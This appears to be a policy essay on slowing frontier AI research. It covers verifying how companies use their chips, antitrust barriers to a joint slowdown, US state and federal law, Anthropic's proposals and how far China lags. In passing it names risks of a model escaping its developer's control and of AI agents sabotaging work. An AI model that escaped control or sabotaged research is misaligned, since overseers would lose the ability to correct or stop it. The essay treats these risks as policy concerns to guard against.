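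Converting chips so that they can run inference but not train large models suits a rule against large training runs, but does little by itself against AI-driven research. Research agents and the production of synthetic training data both run on inference, so a company with a million converted chips could still use all of them to write and analyse code. The conversion also has to be hard to reverse, or the chips become part of the overhang. But if it is permanent, owners will resist because they could not train on those chips after the slowdown.

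### Inspecting a claim that 70% of compute serves customers

Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalent chips and reports that 70% of its compute serves customers. That is 16.8 million of its 24 million chip-hours a day. If an inspector times a few machines and finds that they process an average of two million tokens per chip-hour when serving customers, the company should be serving about 33.6 trillion tokens a day.

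| Record | What it should show | Mismatch that calls for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, leases and a physical count | One million chips | More chips delivered than declared |
| Job logs | 16.8 million chip-hours a day for customers | Busy chips with no recorded job |
| Customer request logs | About 33.6 trillion tokens a day | Far fewer tokens |
| Bills and free accounts | The same number of tokens | Very large accounts that nobody can identify |
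| Electricity meters | Power that rises and falls with demand | Steady power while demand drops |
| Saved models on those chips | Only versions that customers use | New versions |

Now suppose the request logs show only 24 trillion tokens. These account for 12 million chip-hours, or half the company's compute, which leaves the work of 200,000 chips unexplained. The company says it keeps those chips spare for busy hours. If so, many chips should be nearly idle at night, and the electricity meters should show a drop. If power use stays level while customers' requests fall by half, the inspector should ask what else is running.

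Even if the company answers honestly, its claim might still be wrong. If the rule counts shares of the compute in use, as it should, the total excludes the spare chips. Customers then get 500,000 of 800,000 chips, or 62.5%, which is less than the company claimed.

For all of this, the inspector needs only the volumes and times of customers' conversations, not their content, and a sample of large customers can confirm their own figures. Checking that the company does not train on those conversations is more intrusive, because an auditor has to trace where the training data came from.

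Inspectors can also check chips at random. If 200,000 of the 700,000 chips that supposedly serve customers (29%) were doing research, an inspector who examined 20 randomly chosen chip-hours and could recognise research would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 7,000 of the chips (1%) were doing research, 20 checks would find it 18% of the time, and it would take about 300 checks to reach 95%. Random checks can therefore verify the broad division of compute fairly well, but a small sample would probably miss 7,000 chips, which are enough to run a very large number of small experiments.

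### Undeclared chips and rival governments

All these percentages depend on the total, which is wrong if the company has chips it has not reported. The easiest way to find undeclared chips is to compare manufacturers' delivery records with companies' declarations. If the records show five million chips delivered to a country's companies and the companies declare 4.95 million, 50,000 are missing. Breakages and clerical errors might explain a 1% gap, but 50,000 chips is the whole capability allowance of a million-chip company under the August proposal.

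Chips sold before tracking began are harder to trace than new ones. Scher and colleagues would look for them using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, measurements of power consumption, inspections on demand, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These checks work much better for large data centres than for small clusters. Extending the search to smaller owners would also intrude more on privacy, since more of them have nothing to do with frontier AI.

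A government can use its legal powers to do much of the checking on its own companies. It can demand their records, send in auditors without notice, protect employees who report violations and prosecute executives who lie. Heavy penalties can also make up for some weaknesses in detection.

Governments lack most of these powers over each other. The United States cannot subpoena a Chinese ministry, and China cannot protect an American engineer who reports a secret American project. A government could also be running the secret project itself, and its own regulator would then have no wish to find it. Each side would also have reason to distrust hardware checks designed by the other's companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore supports independent verification by both governments, so that neither has to rely on the other's reports. It also places inspectors where the chips are until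 there is hardware that both sides can trust.

Such inspections could expose military secrets as well as commercial ones, because a data centre that trains language models may also do military work. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. A country slowing down on its own could start with job logs, auditors and heavy penalties, and improve its methods over time. Two rival governments would probably have to agree on access to each other's data centres before either slowed down.

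## Who could impose the limits, and what other countries would do

Inspectors can enforce a limit only after someone with authority has imposed it. The leading companies could impose one fastest, because a few chief executives could settle the terms within days. But American law makes it risky for them to agree on a slowdown.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly looks like a restriction of output, and if a court saw it as only that, a safety argument probably wouldn't save it. Companies would face much less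 legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but that wouldn't slow development.

The best-known precedent does not help them. A society of engineers had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that blamed a dangerous race would be making a similar argument. One antitrust specialist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably bars agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

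Each company is still free to slow down on its own. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same is harder to classify. The public offer is part of a policy debate, but if rivals accepted it, a prosecutor could call the exchange an agreement. Lobbying together carries less legal risk because courts protect joint requests for legislation. The companies can therefore ask Congress to slow them all down, and obeying the resulting law would not be a conspiracy.

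### What an exemption would add

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research under antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and members that notify the authorities risk paying only actual damages rather than triple damages. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict members' other research, except where the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore run a joint laboratory under the Act to study sabotage by AI agents, but it would not cover an agreement between them to limit their budgets for capability research.

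In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could usually share technical information about threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar guidance could cover incident reports and weaknesses in models. Discussions of release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation are closer to what the law forbids.

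AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is suspicious of the idea and calls it "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, but he has offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. Most of the Chamber's specialists also opposed an exemption and would welcome guidance. Senators had been willing to go further, and earlier in the year they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption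 to defense bill*.

Guidance binds only the agency that issues it. If the Justice Department approved a slowdown in a letter, customers and state governments could still sue, although Mondaq notes that a court might find the letter persuasive. Only Congress can remove that risk, by passing an exemption. The exemption should name the limits that companies may agree on, such as a cap on research compute, and require a public authority to approve each agreement. It should also have an expiry date, and it should not cover agreements about prices or customers.

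Even then, no company would have to take part. A company that thinks its own research is safe could refuse, or leave once its rivals had slowed down. An exemption would therefore help most in the months before a law is ready.

### Whether existing law reaches research inside a company

Most AI regulation takes effect when a company offers a product to others. A rule about self-improvement has to take effect earlier, when the company uses a model in its own research.

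| Measure | What it covers inside a company | Can it slow research? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Plans for managing catastrophic risk from internal use; regular summaries of risk assessments for the state | Only by holding a company to its published plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | Only in the same way |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, incident reports and security for the most capable models on the European market | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
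| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal force |

California's SB 53 comes closest to imposing these limits. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day waiting period into that framework, California could fine it for using a new model in research on day 10. But the company can change the framework if it publishes its reasons, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

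The EU's law excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers in California. European regulators could still influence such research by making good internal practice a condition for selling later models in Europe.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Amodei welcomes the accord, which he says advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, but none of its three main elements limits the speed of development. Trump's executive order of 2 June is also voluntary, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes its main mechanism as a review before release. That review would not apply to a model that a company never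 intends to release.

Under existing laws, a government could learn something about AI research inside companies, but it would need new legislation to set the pace of that research.

### Amodei's five principles and Anthropic's earlier bill

Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for such legislation:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
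- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- New models wait before they may help to improve later ones.
- Companies have to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he adds that complying with that minimum should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

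Together, these principles would cover research inside companies, which current law mostly does not. The second and fourth matter most for a slowdown, because they would let a government stop a company from using a model internally and delay the model's use in developing the next one. But they set no limit on total research compute. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

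A bill that Anthropic promoted a month earlier was far weaker. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, relaying a report by Politico, says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and it would have to get the order from federal judges in Washington.

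Such a test could rarely stop self-improvement. If each generation of models makes the next one slightly more capable, no single step may create an imminent danger, and by the time one does, a court may have only days to act. Anthropic's June framework had been broader, at least on testing, because it called for mandatory outside tests of automated research that could accelerate other risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

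### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) counts 256 seats for them in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few undecided. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need five more senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 34 more House members and 12 more senators to override a veto.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a strong bill to pass in the first few months of 2027. It would require testing and approval of the most powerful models, going further than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act already before the House. He thinks the Republican defeat could persuade Trump to sign it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious, because Democrats disagree about whether to rely on standards, licences or liability, and the next presidential campaign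 will soon dominate politics. According to the article, a safety rule would have the best chance of passing with support from both parties or as part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the defence budget.

The cautious view seems better supported. Trump has called the danger from AI a hoax, and Hashim's forecast depends on Trump reversing himself within months. A serious incident could change that quickly, so it makes sense to draft a bill beforehand. In October, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation.

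Congress can do some things without the president. Committees can demand documents and testimony, and leading House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours. Such requests could produce the data on research compute and unreleased models needed for a later limit.

The executive branch could act too, though the AI Futures Project thinks it may need Congress to create an agency that can compel audits. The group also thinks states could plausibly enforce some measures. California would be the obvious candidate, since Anthropic and OpenAI are based there. But a state that capped research compute could expect a lawsuit, because the Justice Department still has the AI Litigation Task Force that Trump set up to challenge state AI laws in court (Jones Walker, *AI After The Midterms*, 2026).

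### Objections at home

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect incumbents, because only rich companies can afford to comply. A rule that applies only at the frontier would spare start-ups until they became serious competitors, but they would then face the same inspections as companies with far larger budgets. A government could charge each company for inspections in proportion to the compute it uses, so that the largest companies pay most of the cost.

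The risk of industry capture depends on who writes the limit. Several of the Chamber's specialists would recognise the pattern of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and one warns that it has a long history. That history is a strong argument against a private agreement, but a weaker one against a compute cap in a public statute, because such a cap restricts the largest companies most.

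Officials could also misuse their power to favour one company or punish another. The AI Futures Project sees this as a reason to prefer compute limits to risk assessments, because compute limits apply to every company equally and make corruption easier to prove. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for blocking models, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's October bill would have gone further by involving a judge, but court proceedings take time. A legislature could write numerical limits into law, so that no official has to decide to apply them, and let companies appeal quickly against orders that depend on an official's judgement.

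A slowdown would also delay benefits. Amodei, a former biologist, says he entered the field hoping to cure diseases. If medical advances depend on models that don't exist yet, a year's delay could lead to deaths. But companies would still sell existing models, and a cap on research compute would leave more chips to run them. A delay of one or two years is also easier to defend than an indefinite one. In his September essay, Amodei argued that this much extra time, used for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

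Other critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but judges Anthropic by its lobbying. According to Common Dreams, he says the October draft, which would also have overridden some state laws, is the only federal bill the company has promoted. He proposes writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

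That would be a fair test of the company but less of a test of the policy, because a waiting period written into law binds companies whether or not they are sincere. Insincerity does the most harm while the details are still being decided, because the companies know better than legislators which definitions would leave their research unaffected.

### How far behind China is

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Published estimates of the American lead range from 4 to 14 months, but they measure different things.

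| Estimate | What it measures | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Epoch AI) | Average lag between released models | Release dates show who is ahead |
| About 9 months (ChinaTalk) | The same lag, with unreleased models included | American companies hold back their best models about two months longer |
| 13 to 14 months (ChinaTalk) | The lag if Chinese companies could not follow American work | The American advantage in compute determines the lead |
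| 4 to 8 months (AI Futures Project) | The current lead in capability | Chinese companies keep learning from American ones |
| About a year (AI Futures Project) | Time for China to catch up after a complete American halt | Chinese progress slows without new American models |

ChinaTalk takes the third estimate largely from the Institute for Progress. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead by training on American models' outputs. ChinaTalk suspects they recover somewhat more than half, because they can also wait for data and training environments to become cheaper, and can hear about new methods or steal them.

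The estimates are more consistent than they first appear. If the United States stopped, Chinese companies would need about 7 months to catch up at the old American pace. If they had never learned anything from American models, they would reach the same point 13 or 14 months after the Americans did. They have already learned a good deal from those models and could go on studying the existing ones, so the actual delay should fall between these figures, as the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year does.

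A slowdown uses up the lead less quickly than a halt. If L is the lead in months of normal American progress, and c and u are the Chinese and American paces as shares of the normal American pace, China draws level after

T = L / (c − u)

months. The table uses a lead of 6 months, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. If China needs a year to close it after a halt, its pace is 0.5.

| American pace | China keeps up the normal American pace | China falls to half that pace |
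|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter of normal | 8 months | 24 months |
| Half of normal | 12 months | Never draws level |

A cautious government would speed up again well before these periods ended. In practice, China's pace also depends on the American one, since there is more to copy when American companies move faster. But the table shows why how much China depends on American work matters more than the exact size of the lead.

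ChinaTalk's compute figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over 3 months. A 15% cap on capability research would cut a typical frontier company's research compute by a factor of 4.4 and shorten the lead by about 7 months. The AI Futures Project's stricter minimums would cut research compute 13-fold if nothing leaks from safety research, and shorten the lead by about 12 months. On these numbers, the United States could keep a lead under the cap, though Chinese companies would still close part of it by copying. The calculation assumes that the Chinese companies' own compute does not grow faster and that past trends hold when AI does much of the research.

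The second assumption is weaker for self-improvement than for AI in general. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk finds that Chinese companies are closest to the frontier in coding by AI agents. One reason is that they can test code copied from an American model by running it, even when they cannot see the model's reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data copiers harvest by 90 to 99%, but it expects copiers to find ways around the safeguards.

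Theft could matter even more. American companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign government out of their systems, according to the AI Futures Project, so if a company races ahead, China may steal its best model soon after it is finished. If the companies used a slowdown to improve security, the United States might have a larger lead when the lead matters most. Amodei would also tighten controls on chips, and he supports three bills that would do so. Delaying releases would also protect the lead, because Chinese companies would have older models to copy, but it would not slow self-improvement inside American companies.

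Taken together, the estimates suggest that the United States could halt AI development for perhaps 6 to 12 months, or partially slow it for one to two years, before losing its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

### What an agreement between governments could add

Whether one or two years is enough depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, even with AI's help, and that the United States therefore needs China's cooperation. Amodei mentions such cooperation only briefly and seems to expect that good choices at home can make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project estimates that American action alone could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

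A government might agree to limits for selfish reasons. In Carlsmith's example, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. As in Conitzer's Stag Hunt, each country does best by doing what the other does. Rushing while the rival holds back would raise a country's own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, which few advantages could justify. The argument fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government would rush whatever the other did.

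*AI 2040* assumes that the United States and China reach a deal before either has seriously regulated its own companies. The AI Futures Project now thinks domestic regulation may well come first. American rules could lead China to adopt similar ones for its own safety, and would give both sides tested methods to put into a treaty. The treaty would still need stricter checks than the domestic rules. Without preparation, the two governments might have to shut down most of their AI chips until inspectors could see what the chips were doing. The MIRI draft treaty would also restrict research.

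Talks have begun, but on much smaller matters. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a plainer name, though Reuters reported that China valued Washington's use of "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The response suggests Beijing is willing to talk, but it did not commit China to any limit on AI research. An incident channel could still be a useful start, since each government would learn how the other describes an accident and how quickly it reports one.

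Negotiators would have to resolve a tension in the American position between coordinating with China on safety and denying it advanced chips, both of which Amodei supports. The chip controls make a domestic slowdown safer for the United States, but China may see an offer of joint restraint as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent. The United States could relax some controls in return for inspections, but any chips China received would add to the overhang if the agreement collapsed.

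Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects even a temporary pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. On either approach, the United States has the most to offer early, while Chinese companies are still behind.
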